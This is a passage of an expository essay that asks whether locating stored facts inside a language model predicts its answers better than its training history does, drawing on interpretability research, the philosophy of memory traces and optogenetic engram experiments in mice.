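# Does Locating Stored Knowledge in a Neural Network Predict More Than Its Training History Does?

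## What is being compared, and how a gain in prediction is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. Some continuations state facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives a typical example, in which the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". When the researchers added random noise to the model's encoding of "The Space Needle", that probability fell to 0.001. The answer therefore depended on the name, not just on the general form of the sentence.

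One way to predict whether the model will complete such a sentence correctly, without asking it, is to count the training documents that mention the Space Needle together with Seattle and apply a rule fitted to other facts. This kind of rule is a behavioural law, meaning that it links what went into training to what comes out, using only things an outsider can observe. Such laws can predict quite well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found that model size and topic frequency alone explain 60% of the variance in how well 16 models recalled scholarly references. The other way is to look inside the model for the place where the fact seems to be stored. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts about subjects such as landmarks and people to a band of middle layers, and took this as evidence about where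 the model stores them.

To tell whether locating stored knowledge in a network yields correct predictions that we would miss by relying on its training history, we need to specify fairly exactly what each method may use and what counts as a gain.

### Weights, layers and facts

A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A small language model today has about a billion of them. Training starts from random values, shows the network batches of text, and after each batch adjusts every weight slightly to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. The training data affects the model only by changing the weights, which stay fixed once training stops.

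A random number generator sets the starting weights and shuffles the data, beginning from a number called the random seed. Two runs on identical data with different seeds end with different weights, but how much their behaviour differs depends on what is measured. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty training runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and found highly consistent training dynamics with a few outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured agreement token by token and found that models from different seeds converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" or "of" than on rare tokens and content words. The answer to a factual question is nearly always a content word, and often a rare name, so seeds may matter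 more for facts than the overall similarity of the runs suggests.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same design. At every token position the model keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer adds two contributions to it. The attention part brings in information from other positions. The MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the state by a matrix of weights, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

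$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention moves information between positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. The Space Needle prompt needs both, because information about the tower has to become available at the word "Needle", and attention then has to carry it to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the city's name.

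Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the test is whether the model produces the object. This format suits both methods of prediction. To count how often a fact appears, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) approximates its frequency by the number of training documents that contain both the subject and the object. To locate a fact, Meng and colleagues ask which internal states matter while the model processes the subject's name.

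### Why complete information leaves nothing to compare

Write $D$ for the training data, $s$ for the seed, $\theta$ for the finished weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for the model's output. Then

$$\theta = A(D, s), \qquad y = f(x; \theta),$$

where $A$ is the training procedure with all its settings and $f$ is the network's computation. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use nearly the same notation for data attribution, which tries to predict how outputs would change with different training data.

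Anyone who has the exact weights $\theta$ can run the model on $x$ and read off $y$, so the training history (the data, its order and repetition, and the training settings) adds nothing to the prediction. Someone with the exact data, seed and procedure could also predict $y$ without being given the weights, by repeating the training to get the same $\theta$ and running the model on $x$.

For a long time, the second half of that symmetry held only in theory. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of a sum affects its result. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. A faithful repeat of a published recipe therefore ends in slightly different weights,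 even with the same seed. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed this obstacle for a model of 1.61 billion weights. They fixed the order of every sum on every type of hardware, computed each random number directly from the seed and a position index, and defined the data as a single stream that does not depend on how many machines read it. Anyone can now replay any step of the run on one ordinary machine and compare the result bit for bit. Training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software, and since replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, the scheme relies on many auditors who each check some steps. Exact repeatability has also reached larger models. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is deterministic to the last bit from end to end.

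A similar qualification applies to $y = f(x;\theta)$. Even exact weights determine the output for a given input only if the order of arithmetic is also fixed. On most servers that order, and therefore the rounding, depends on which other users' requests the machine handles in the same batch. This is a practical complication that doesn't change the principle.

So the original question has no interesting answer for an observer with unlimited information or unlimited computing power. With enough computing power, the observer could predict "Seattle" by replaying the training run, but this would be impractical. In practice, we compare a summary of the history, such as a document count, with an internal readout of a few numbers from a network with billions, and both leave out a great deal.

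Counting exact copies of a passage can miss much of the relevant information in the training history, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model, collected 50-token passages that it could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data, and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, even though its training data contained no exact copies. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments had survived the deletion, and some passages were simple patterns, like counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. With a broader filter that also removed partial matches, the share dropped to about 1%.

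The seed is a different sort of omission, because no summary of the data can make up for it. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any prediction $\hat f$ made from the data alone into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big],$$

with the average running over seeds. Better use of the data can shrink the first term to zero. The second stays the same whatever one does, unless one fixes the seed and the data order. A readout comes from one particular trained model, in which the seed has already had its effect, so here an internal measurement could in principle supply something that data counts never will. The model's answers to other questions could supply it too, and a fair comparison has to allow for them.

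The comparison should also account for the computation needed to extract a prediction. Standard information theory leaves this out. For example, it treats an encrypted message as carrying as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, even for a reader without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces the usual quantity with one that counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. A model's weights resemble the encrypted message. They determine every answer the model will give, but getting a particular answer from them without running the model takes work. It also takes work to extract predictions from a raw training corpus of a trillion tokens.

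### The predictive increment

Let $Y$ equal 1 if the model gives the right object for prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $H$ be a summary of the training history, $B$ a record of the model's outputs on other prompts, and $R$ an internal readout. Write $\text{Acc}^\star$ for the best accuracy on new cases that any predictor can reach with the information in brackets. The predictive increment is

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}^\star(H, B, R, x) - \text{Acc}^\star(H, B, x).$$

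Under this definition $\Delta$ cannot be negative, since a predictor can always ignore $R$. A measured $\Delta$ can still fall below zero, because real predictors learn from limited samples and can overfit the extra input.

Comparing the readout's score with the history's score can hide what the readout adds. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains this problem for probes, small classifiers that try to recover a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's hidden states. Researchers usually subtracted the score of a simple baseline, here the identity of the word, from the probe's score. But a hidden state that encoded only the unusual cases, where the word alone would mislead, would score below the baseline because those cases are few, even though it would hold exactly the information the baseline lacks. The paper instead scores the baseline and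 the hidden state together, then subtracts the score of the baseline alone. In the language model ELMo, the usual subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The corrected measure gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers. The predictive increment uses this corrected measure, with training history and outside behaviour as the baseline.

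An increment can look better than it is if the readout is taken too close to the answer. A transformer's hidden state at the last layer and last position contains everything the model needs to emit "Seattle", so a readout taken there predicts the output almost perfectly, but using it is little more than running the model. A serious test therefore restricts what $R$ may include. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), for instance, took readouts only on inputs whose outputs the predictor had already seen, and scored predictions on other inputs.

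The baseline may also be weak. If its counts are poor, a readout can seem to improve prediction just by recovering facts about the training history that better counts would have supplied. Behavioural laws can also look better than they are when the baseline is weak. Liu, Wang and colleagues predicted that OLMo-7B would recall an English fact whenever its subject and object appeared together in at least 108 documents, and this was right 82% of the time. But the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so guessing "recalled" every time would have done nearly as well. The researchers had also chosen the threshold using the same facts they scored.

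### An upper limit, and an example with numbers

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how large a gain can be. Their setting has no training history in it. The baseline consists of a model's answers to some queries plus whatever explanation the model gives of itself, and the proof treats these as one block of prior information. It uses nothing about where that block came from, only that the outcome has two values. Putting a history summary into the block is therefore an adaptation of their result, but a safe one:

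$$0 \le \Delta \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; R \mid H, B, x)}.$$

The quantity $I$ is conditional mutual information, given here in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It measures how much the readout reduces uncertainty about the outcome for someone who already knows the history, the behaviour and the prompt.

To prove the bound, let $\eta$ be the probability of recall given everything available to the predictor. The best policy is to guess "recalled" when $\eta$ is at least one half, and its accuracy is one half plus the average distance of $\eta$ from one half. Adding the readout changes $\eta$, so accuracy can rise by at most the average size of that change. By Pinsker's inequality, each change is at most the square root of half the information divergence between the old and new probabilities. The average of these divergences is the conditional mutual information. Because the square root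 is a concave function, the average change is at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information.

Now take facts that the training data stated ten times each, and suppose the model recalls 60% of them. Someone who knows only the count can do no better than guess "recalled" for all, and scores 60%. Add a readout that fires for 90% of the recalled facts and for 20% of the others. Out of 100 facts:

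| | Recalled | Not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Readout fires | 54 | 8 |
| Readout silent | 6 | 32 |

Guessing "recalled" exactly when the readout fires is right for 54 + 32 = 86 facts, an increment of 26 percentage points. The information is about 0.27 nats, and the square root of half of that is about 0.37, so the limit is about 37 points. Most of the gap between 26 and 37 arises because the probability of recall drops from 60% to about 16% when the readout does not fire, and the drop from 60% to 50% does not improve accuracy, since "recalled" remains the better guess until the probability falls below 50%.

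The same readout can also add nothing to accuracy. Suppose the model recalls 95% of facts stated a thousand times, and the readout still fires for 90% of recalled facts and 20% of missed ones. Among 1,000 such facts, it doesn't fire for 95 that the model recalls and 40 that it misses. "Recalled" is still the better guess for these facts, at about 70%, so the readout changes no predictions and the increment is zero. Yet it carries about 0.06 nats of information, and the limit is about 18 points. Accuracy doesn't reflect changes in confidence that leave the prediction the same. A study that tests readouts on famous facts, where frequency alone already predicts success, could therefore miss a signal that would show up clearly among obscure ones. Scoring the predicted probabilities, as Hewitt and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

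Both calculations leave out $B$. If asking the model a rephrased question sorts the ten-times facts as well as the readout does, most of the 26 points may disappear.

### Three claims that often run together

Papers on stored knowledge tend to move between three claims: that training leaves traces, that the traces are localised, and that locating them improves prediction. A trace here means a lasting change inside the system, caused by an experience, that can affect later behaviour. A trace is localised if it is confined to a small, identifiable part of the weights, such as a layer, a set of neurons or a direction.

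Training only alters a neural network's weights, so there is little doubt that it leaves traces in them. There is also evidence that people can read some of these traces. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) shows that measurements of certain linear structures inside a model predict, with some accuracy, how often individual terms occurred in its training data. They are worse at predicting how often a subject and an object occurred together. A measurement that only reflects word counts adds nothing, by definition, for someone who already has those counts, but it may be the only training history available to someone studying a model whose developer keeps the data secret.

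Localisation is a further hypothesis, because a trace could be spread thinly over the whole network and still have its effect. Meng and colleagues place the recall of a fact in the MLPs of certain middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that neurons, attention heads and layers do not appear to be the natural parts of a network, and cite work suggesting that some representations span several layers. Barez and colleagues add that an analysis may find one genuine pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

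Knowing where a fact is stored need not help predict whether the model recalls it. If every fact is stored in the same middle layers, the location is the same for the Space Needle as for a tower the model has never got right, so it can't distinguish the facts the model recalls from those it doesn't. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. The strength or quality of what is stored there might still differ from fact to fact, but that has to be measured and then compared with the count as a predictor. Conversely, a readout pooled from the entire network could improve predictions without locating anything.

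Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The predictive increment tests the prediction part of this definition. A location that adds no predictive increment could still help an engineer choose which weights to change. Whether it does is a separate experimental question, which *Does Localization Inform Editing?* addresses.

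## Whether past experience can explain behaviour without a stored trace

When people are asked "What is the capital of France?", they answer "Paris" because of something they heard or read earlier. Bertrand Russell discussed this example in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). Like nearly everyone, he thought, on balance, that the earlier experience changed the brain and that this change now produces the answer. But he pointed out that nobody had observed the change, and that psychologists could state every law of memory they knew by citing only the past experience, the present question and the answer.

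### Semon's engram and Russell's alternative

Russell was responding to Richard Semon, a German zoologist whose *Die Mneme* (1904) introduced the word "engram". In Semon's account, a stimulus excites an organism, which returns to rest when the stimulus ends. Its new resting state differs from the old one, which we can tell because the organism now reacts differently. The engram is this lasting difference. Semon added two laws, that excitations occurring together leave a single connected engram, and that when part of the original situation recurs, it revives the whole. So the smell of peat smoke can bring back an entire occasion on which someone smelled it before.

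Russell separated what people had observed from what Semon had supposed. Semon admitted he could say only that the engram must be some material change in the body. Without the engram, his account leaves an observable law that if a complex stimulus has caused a complex reaction, part of that stimulus will later tend to cause the whole reaction. Russell noted that this law would also have to account for the influence of frequency. More generally, he thought purely psychological laws would take the form "A, B, C,... in the past, together with X now, cause Y now". If you tell an Englishman that he has a smut on his nose, he wipes it off, but a Frenchman who knows no English does nothing. In this example, the words are X, and the years of hearing English are A, B and C. Russell concluded that, given how little physiologists knew, adding an engram to such laws did not simplify them.

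Russell called this mnemic causation, meaning that a past event is part of the immediate cause of a present response. *Russell on Mnemic Causation* (Bernecker, 2001) quotes the philosopher C. D. Broad on how this differs from the trace theory. If the trace theory is right, inspecting someone's body and mind at any moment between an experience and its recollection would reveal something that represents the experience. Russell's alternative requires the person to go on existing between the two, but the inspection would find no such representation.

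Broad objected that a perception which ended last year cannot do anything now. Bernecker replies that Russell did not believe causes do anything. For Russell, a causal law is a regularity in which events of one kind follow events of another, and a regularity can span a year as well as a second. Bernecker also argues that some interval, however short, separates every cause from its effect, so Broad's objection would count against ordinary causes too. This second reply is weaker, because in a continuous process one can always find a further state inside any interval, whereas mnemic causation is the claim that, for memory, no such state carries the effect.

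Russell mostly recommended mnemic causation as a method: while nobody can observe the engram, state the laws without it. He also considered a bolder claim, that the past would still matter even to someone who knew everything about the present. Write $H$ for a person's entire past, $S$ for the complete present state of their body, $x$ for the present stimulus and $Y$ for the response. On the engram theory,

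$$P(Y \mid S, x, H) = P(Y \mid S, x).$$

Once the present state is fixed, the past makes no further difference to behaviour, so two people in exactly the same state would tend to respond alike, however different their lives had been. The bolder claim is that their pasts could still make them respond differently.

Evidence from brain damage cannot settle which is right. Damage can destroy memories, which shows that a suitable brain state is necessary for remembering. The engram theory requires the state to be sufficient, without the past event itself, and damage does not show that. Russell said that conclusive proof would require us to see differences in people's brains that match differences in what they know, such as those between English and French speakers, or between people who remember visiting New York and people who have never been there. Such observations were far out of reach in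 1921.

Russell still adopted the engram as his working hypothesis. Habits occur in plants as well as in minds, so mnemic causation would have to operate in physiology too, and would set living matter apart from the rest of physics. Magnetised steel also behaves according to its history while looking just like ordinary steel, and in that case it is much easier to suppose that a microscopic change carries the effect. Russell thought it possible but unlikely that mnemic causation was the ultimate explanation.

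### The step from a cause to a trace

In remarks from the 1940s, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined recognising a man he had seen years before and remembering his name, and asked why anything in his nervous system had to have stored it. He saw no reason why every psychological regularity must have a physiological counterpart. He thought that if this conflicts with our idea of a cause, we should change the idea. He also imagined plants whose seeds always grow into the kind of plant that produced them, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. A botanist could predict what would grow only by finding out where the seed came from. Real seeds are not like this, but Wittgenstein wanted to show that we cannot rule out such a case in advance.

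In those years, the psychologist Karl Lashley was searching for the trace without success. He cut pieces out of rats' cortex and compared the size and position of each lesion with the rats' performance in a maze. He concluded that memories spread throughout the cortex and have no particular location there, as Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) recount in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*. This counted against localised traces but left open whether memories leave traces at all.

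"Remembering", published by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher in 1966, revived the philosophical case for traces. In its best-known example, a painter paints a landscape he believes he made up, but his parents recognise it as the view from a house where the family lived many years before. He remembers nothing of that time. He still seems to have painted the view from memory, because the only reasonable explanation of the match is that he once saw it. From such cases Martin and Deutscher concluded that people remember something only if their earlier experience of it helped to cause the present recollection. De Brigard (2020), in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*, reads their argument as an inference to the best explanation, since as a deduction it would assume what it set out to prove.

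Martin and Deutscher then argued that a cause cannot act across a gap in time. The painter saw the view long before he painted it, so some state must have lasted through the interval. The experience caused that state, and the state caused the painting. They added that it must be a "structural analogue" of what the person experienced, though it need not mirror every feature.

The second step needs the premise about gaps in time, and nothing in the painter's story supports that premise. Heil (1978) argued in *Traces of Things Past* that trace theories are philosophical theories mistaken for empirical hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* entry treats them as empirical, but with evidence that comes from physics. The working assumption is that large-scale objects never act on each other across time without some mechanism in between. This could be wrong, but anyone who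 rejects it needs to offer an alternative framework, and the mere possibility of mnemic causation does not provide one.

Norman Malcolm, a student of Wittgenstein's, accepted the first step but rejected the second. In *Memory and Mind* (1977), he imagines that you tell someone you saw a boat capsize last week. She asks how you know, and you reply that you saw it happen. In ordinary life, this is a complete causal explanation. If she then asked whether you were certain that a causal process had been running ever since, the question would seem strange and irrelevant. Malcolm concluded that expressions such as "because of" and "due to" do not imply that any process fills the time between cause and effect. De Brigard stresses that this point concerns explanation and leaves open whether such a process physically occurs. If the experience alone explains a recollection as well as the experience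 plus a trace does, we have no reason to add the trace.

### Two witnesses to one event

De Brigard replies by changing the example so that the experience no longer explains what happened. You and your friend Mary, whose eyesight is about as good as yours, stand side by side and look straight at the boat as it capsizes. Later, you remember the event and Mary does not. Since you both saw it, having seen it cannot explain the difference. Perhaps Mary was not paying attention, has seen so many boats capsize lately that she cannot pick out this one, took a drug that causes amnesia, or has a disease that affects her memory. De Brigard argues that any such explanation refers to a causal process that ran differently in the two of you. The same applies if Mary remembers more than you do, including a red fender on the boat's side, because she looked at it closely.

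He compares this with two people who both swallow cyanide. One dies, while the other turns pink and short of breath but survives. If a coroner had to explain only the death, "cyanide" would be enough, and asking whether a causal process really linked the swallowing to the death would sound as odd as it did with the boat. To explain both cases, the coroner has to say what happened inside each body. Perhaps the survivor had a lot of hydroxocobalamin, a form of vitamin B12, in her blood, and it bound much of the cyanide.

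De Brigard supports the comparison with James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, in which a good explanation must let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. "He swallowed cyanide" lets us answer one such question, because without the cyanide he would have lived. To know what could have saved him afterwards, we need the steps between the poisoning and the death. Nitrites, for example, could have prevented the death by turning some of the blood's haemoglobin into a form that captures cyanide. For memory, De Brigard looks for something between the event and the recollection that would have changed the outcome if someone had altered it. He therefore rewrites Martin and Deutscher's condition so that the experience and a trace together cause the recollection.

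A defender of Malcolm might answer that he was writing only about cases in which people do remember. De Brigard doubts that anyone can separate those cases from the rest. He imagines three more witnesses. Al remembers the boat and its red bow but not which way it flipped. Bea remembers the red bow but gets the side wrong. Cory gets the side right but remembers the bow as purple. If only flawless recollection counted as remembering, hardly any memories would qualify, so an account of remembering also has to cover gaps and mistakes.

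### Whether a finer history would do

The example of the two witnesses shows that having seen the boat does not by itself explain who remembers it. It does not yet show that the missing factor is a trace, because most of the differences De Brigard suggests are events in Mary's past. Her inattention, the other capsizes she watched and the drug she took can all go on Russell's list of past events A, B and C, which he never limited to one event.

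Suppose that 100 people watch the boat and 60 of them remember it a month later. For someone who knows only that they all saw it, the best guess is that everyone remembers, which is correct for 60 people. Suppose also that 60 people were watching closely, of whom 54 remember, and 40 were distracted, of whom 6 remember. Someone who knows who was watching closely can guess that those people remember and the others don't, which is correct for 54 + 34 = 88 people. If the six attentive people who forgot were the only ones who took a sedative that evening, someone who knows this too can guess correctly for 94. A brain scan might have identified the same six people, but that person would have learned nothing new from it.

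Woodward's test does not favour the trace here either. "If Mary had paid attention, she would have remembered" is a claim about what would have happened if things had been different, and it does not refer to anything stored inside her. De Brigard considers the related objection that many ways of altering memory are psychological, such as dividing people's attention or giving them misleading information later, and replies that these must ultimately work by changing the brain. That is very likely true, but it only explains how inattention affects memory. To show that the explanation from attention is worse, he needs a question that facts about the brain can answer and facts about Mary's past cannot.

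One such question is why the six distracted people remembered the boat anyway. An even more detailed history might explain it. But people who see the same scene have different brains, much as two training runs on the same data can have different seeds, and chance events in the brain may determine whether a weak memory lasts. A measurement of the person's present state might capture such differences, which an outsider's record of past events will not contain.

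It is also hard to predict the effects of untried treatments from past experience alone. De Brigard cites a 1963 experiment in which Flexner and colleagues injected puromycin, a drug that blocks protein production, into the hippocampus of trained mice. The hippocampus is essential for remembering events, and the drug impaired the mice's memory of what they had recently learned. We can add puromycin injections to a list of past events that lead to forgetting, but the list gives no reason to expect the same from a different drug. Someone who thinks that lasting memory requires new proteins in the cells of the hippocampus can predict that any drug that blocks protein production there will also impair memory, and experiments can test that prediction.

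### Bernecker's argument for traces

Bernecker defends mnemic causation against Broad but argues that it fails to explain parts of our ordinary notion of memory. He treats the trace as a theoretical construct, like the equator, so his case for traces rests on what the concept helps to explain.

In Bernecker's first example, Oscar has a car accident and tells Bert about it. A second accident wipes out Oscar's memory of the first, Bert tells him the story, and Oscar later retells it. The first accident helped to cause the retelling, yet Oscar does not remember the accident. Theories with and without a stored trace can both explain why, since the causal route ran through Bert. Bernecker then asks where the information is, in a normal case, between the experience and the recollection. A defender of mnemic causation can say that the person simply keeps a disposition to recall the event. Bernecker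 replies that a disposition can last only if some process sustains it, and that without such a process, memory would resemble telepathy.

Russell had already rejected the demand that a disposition have a continuous basis. He held that a disposition is only the part of a causal law that refers to the past. Bernecker himself, in defending mnemic causation, allowed that a regularity can span a gap in time. If a cause does not need a continuous basis, it is hard to see why a disposition should.

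Bernecker's main argument contrasts encoding, in which an experience enters memory, with retrieval, in which it is recalled. In one example, a depressed man recalls every meeting as unpleasant, including one that really was. Bernecker denies that the man is remembering that meeting, because he would have recalled it as unpleasant even if it had gone well. Encoding therefore requires that a different experience would have led to a different memory.

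Retrieval has no such requirement. Suppose Bert takes a drug that makes him believe any credible suggestion about his past. When he recalls something without prompting, he is remembering it, even though he would have said the same thing without any memory of it if someone had suggested it. Mnemic causation has only one link, from experience to recall. If that link has to meet the stricter requirement, Bert's genuine memory doesn't count as a memory, but if it doesn't have to, the depressed man counts as remembering when he is right only by luck. Bernecker concludes that encoding and retrieval must be separate stages, with a trace between them.

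It seems possible to draw this distinction using history alone. A law could require that, if nobody had made any suggestions, a different experience would have led the person to give a different report. That condition mentions only the experience, the suggestions and the report, not a stored trace. The argument is also about which cases count as remembering, and prediction does not depend on that. Anyone who knows about the man's depression can predict how he will describe the meeting, whether or not his description counts as a memory.

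### Reactivating labelled cells in mice

In 2001 Bernecker still agreed with Russell that the physiological evidence was inconclusive. He suggested that Russell would have accepted it as proof if a surgeon could produce a particular memory by rearranging synapses, the connections between neurons, and erase it by removing some of them. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had come closest, by stimulating the brains of conscious patients during epilepsy surgery. Of 520 patients whose temporal lobes he stimulated, 40 reported flashbacks, including one of a Seven-Up bottling plant. But Penfield did not test whether stimulating the same spot again would bring back the same kind of memory.

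Optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light, made a more precise experiment possible. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used mice whose active neurons produce a protein that later makes those neurons fire under blue light. The drug doxycycline blocks this labelling, so the researchers could choose which period to label by removing the drug from the mice's diet and then restoring it. They targeted the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where being in any one place activates only about 2–4% of the main type of cell, and different places activate different cells.

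Twelve mice first spent five days getting used to chamber A, with the light sometimes on and sometimes off. They rarely froze, which is how mice show fear. The researchers then withdrew the doxycycline for two days and moved the mice to a different chamber, B, where a tone came with an electric shock. With the drug back in their diet, the mice returned to the harmless chamber A for five days of tests. They now froze significantly more when the light was on than when it was off. Three other groups showed no such effect:

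| Group | Mice | Shock in chamber B | Cells that respond to light | Freezing under light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 12 | Yes | Those active in B | About 15% of the time |
| No shock | 12 | No | Those active in B | No increase |
| No light-sensitive protein | 12 | Yes | None | No increase |
| Wrong place | 5 | Yes | Those active in harmless chamber C | No significant increase |

Mice that return to the place where they received a shock typically freeze about 60% of the time, so 15% is a weak effect. Freezing rose to about 25% in five mice with a one-day labelling period, which labelled fewer irrelevant cells, and to about 35% in six mice that received light on both sides of the brain.

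Ramirez and colleagues distinguish blocking a process, which tests whether it is necessary, from artificially producing it, which tests whether it is sufficient. There is evidence of both sorts for cells of this kind. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), a review of later experiments, lists one in which inhibiting them during recall weakened the fear response. But "sufficient" here means that making the cells fire is enough to produce freezing in a mouse that has already learned to be afraid, whereas Russell wanted to know whether the brain state is enough without the past event. Every mouse in the main group had received the shock, so a believer in mnemic causation could say that the past shock and the present firing caused the freezing together. On this view, the light replaced only the present stimulus, Russell's X.

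The mice with cells labelled in the wrong place are a problem for this reading. They had also received the shock, and the light also acted on cells in their dentate gyrus, but they did not freeze. To predict which mice will freeze, the law has to include which cells were active at the time of the shock. That is still a fact about the past, but it is about the inside of the animal, so the law no longer relies only on what an outsider can observe.

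Other experiments bear on the case of Mary, who saw the boat and forgot it. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), researchers labelled cells in 17-day-old mice while some of the mice received shocks, an experience that mice of this age normally forget. At 63 days, in a new chamber with the light off, both groups froze only at background levels. With the light on, only the mice that had received shocks froze significantly more. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* (2022) describes a similar recovery one day after training so weak that the mice no longer showed any memory of it. So two animals that both seem from their behaviour to have forgotten may differ in whether they retain a trace that some other cue could reactivate.

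*Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* (2026) points out that light also changes the excitability of neurons outside the labelled set, so the labelled cells may not account for the whole effect. The results also don't show that a memory is stored in only one place. Liu and colleagues think a single episode probably leaves several engrams along the hippocampus, some of which could revive the fear independently.

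Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, came closer to what Russell asked for by leaving out the original experience. A mouse normally learns to avoid a smell that comes with a shock. The researchers replaced the smell with stimulation of a single structure in the olfactory system, and the shock with stimulation of a pathway that produces aversion. In other mice, they used a pathway that produces reward. The mice then chose between acetophenone, an odour that activates the stimulated olfactory structure, and carvone, which does not. Mice trained with the aversion pathway avoided acetophenone and those trained with the reward pathway preferred it, and this depended on the two stimulations having occurred together. A law such as "this smell with a shock in the past, this smell now" would not have predicted this result, because the training included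 no smell or shock.

Vetere and colleagues also compared brain activity during recall in mice with natural and artificial aversive memories, and found a correlation of 0.77 across 18 regions. The correlation was 0.80 in mice that had received only the smell or its artificial substitute and had learned no association, so it is limited evidence that the two kinds of memory are alike. Stronger evidence is that both depended on activity in the same part of the amygdala.

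Even here, the pulses of light during training were past events, and a defender of mnemic causation could add them to the list of past causes. Ruling that out would require creating the same brain state without any learning. Nobody can do this with a brain, but a neural network's finished weights can be copied to a computer that played no part in the training. The copy gives the same answers as the original, so for networks the present state is sufficient, and mnemic causation can still serve only as a way to predict answers from the training data without looking inside the network.

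## Whether a postulated trace is a real part of the system or shorthand for its history

Even if a network's finished weights carry the whole effect of its training, saying that a model has "stored" the location of the Space Needle can mean two things. It may mean that some part of the weights holds this fact, or it may only be shorthand for the fact that the training data paired the tower with Seattle often enough for the model to answer correctly. Psychologists and philosophers argued about the same ambiguity in the 1940s and 1950s, when theories of learning referred to inner states that nobody could inspect.

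### Why unobserved states can seem dispensable

The psychologist Clark Hull explained an animal's responses partly by its "habit strength", which grows with the number of rewards the animal has had. An experimenter can observe the rewards and the responses, but not the habit strength. If one equation relates habit strength to rewards and another relates responses to habit strength, the two could be combined into one that relates responses directly to rewards. Hull himself asked why anyone should use several equations when one would do.

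Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, extended this worry to every unobserved entity in science. If terms for such entities fail to connect observations with each other, they are useless. If they succeed, a law that connects the observations directly could replace them. So we don't need them in either case.

Some theoretical terms are easy to replace with observable quantities. The rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks is wrong about some heavy woods and hollow iron spheres. A better rule is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so we can write that instead and lose nothing. Many theoretical terms have no such definition, and Hempel found no conclusive argument either way on whether observations could in principle define them all.

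The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that a theory can do without these terms even when they have no definition. Suppose a theory, together with an observation $O_1$, implies another observation $O_2$. Then the theory alone implies "if $O_1$, then $O_2$", a sentence that mentions only observable things. The collection of all such sentences that the theory implies supports every deduction from observations to observations that the theory did. Craig showed how to turn this collection into a system of axioms, as long as a mechanical procedure can recognise the theory's terms, axioms and valid proofs. Roughly, his method lists the observational consequences one by one and makes each an axiom. In the usual version, the $n$th axiom is the $n$th consequence written out $n$ times and joined by "and". To check whether a sentence is an axiom, one can count the repetitions and run the list that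 far.

The new system always has infinitely many axioms, even when a few would imply the rest. For memory, it would resemble a list with a separate entry for every possible life and every question the person might then be asked. Craig admitted that such axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight", and Hempel considered them practically unmanageable.

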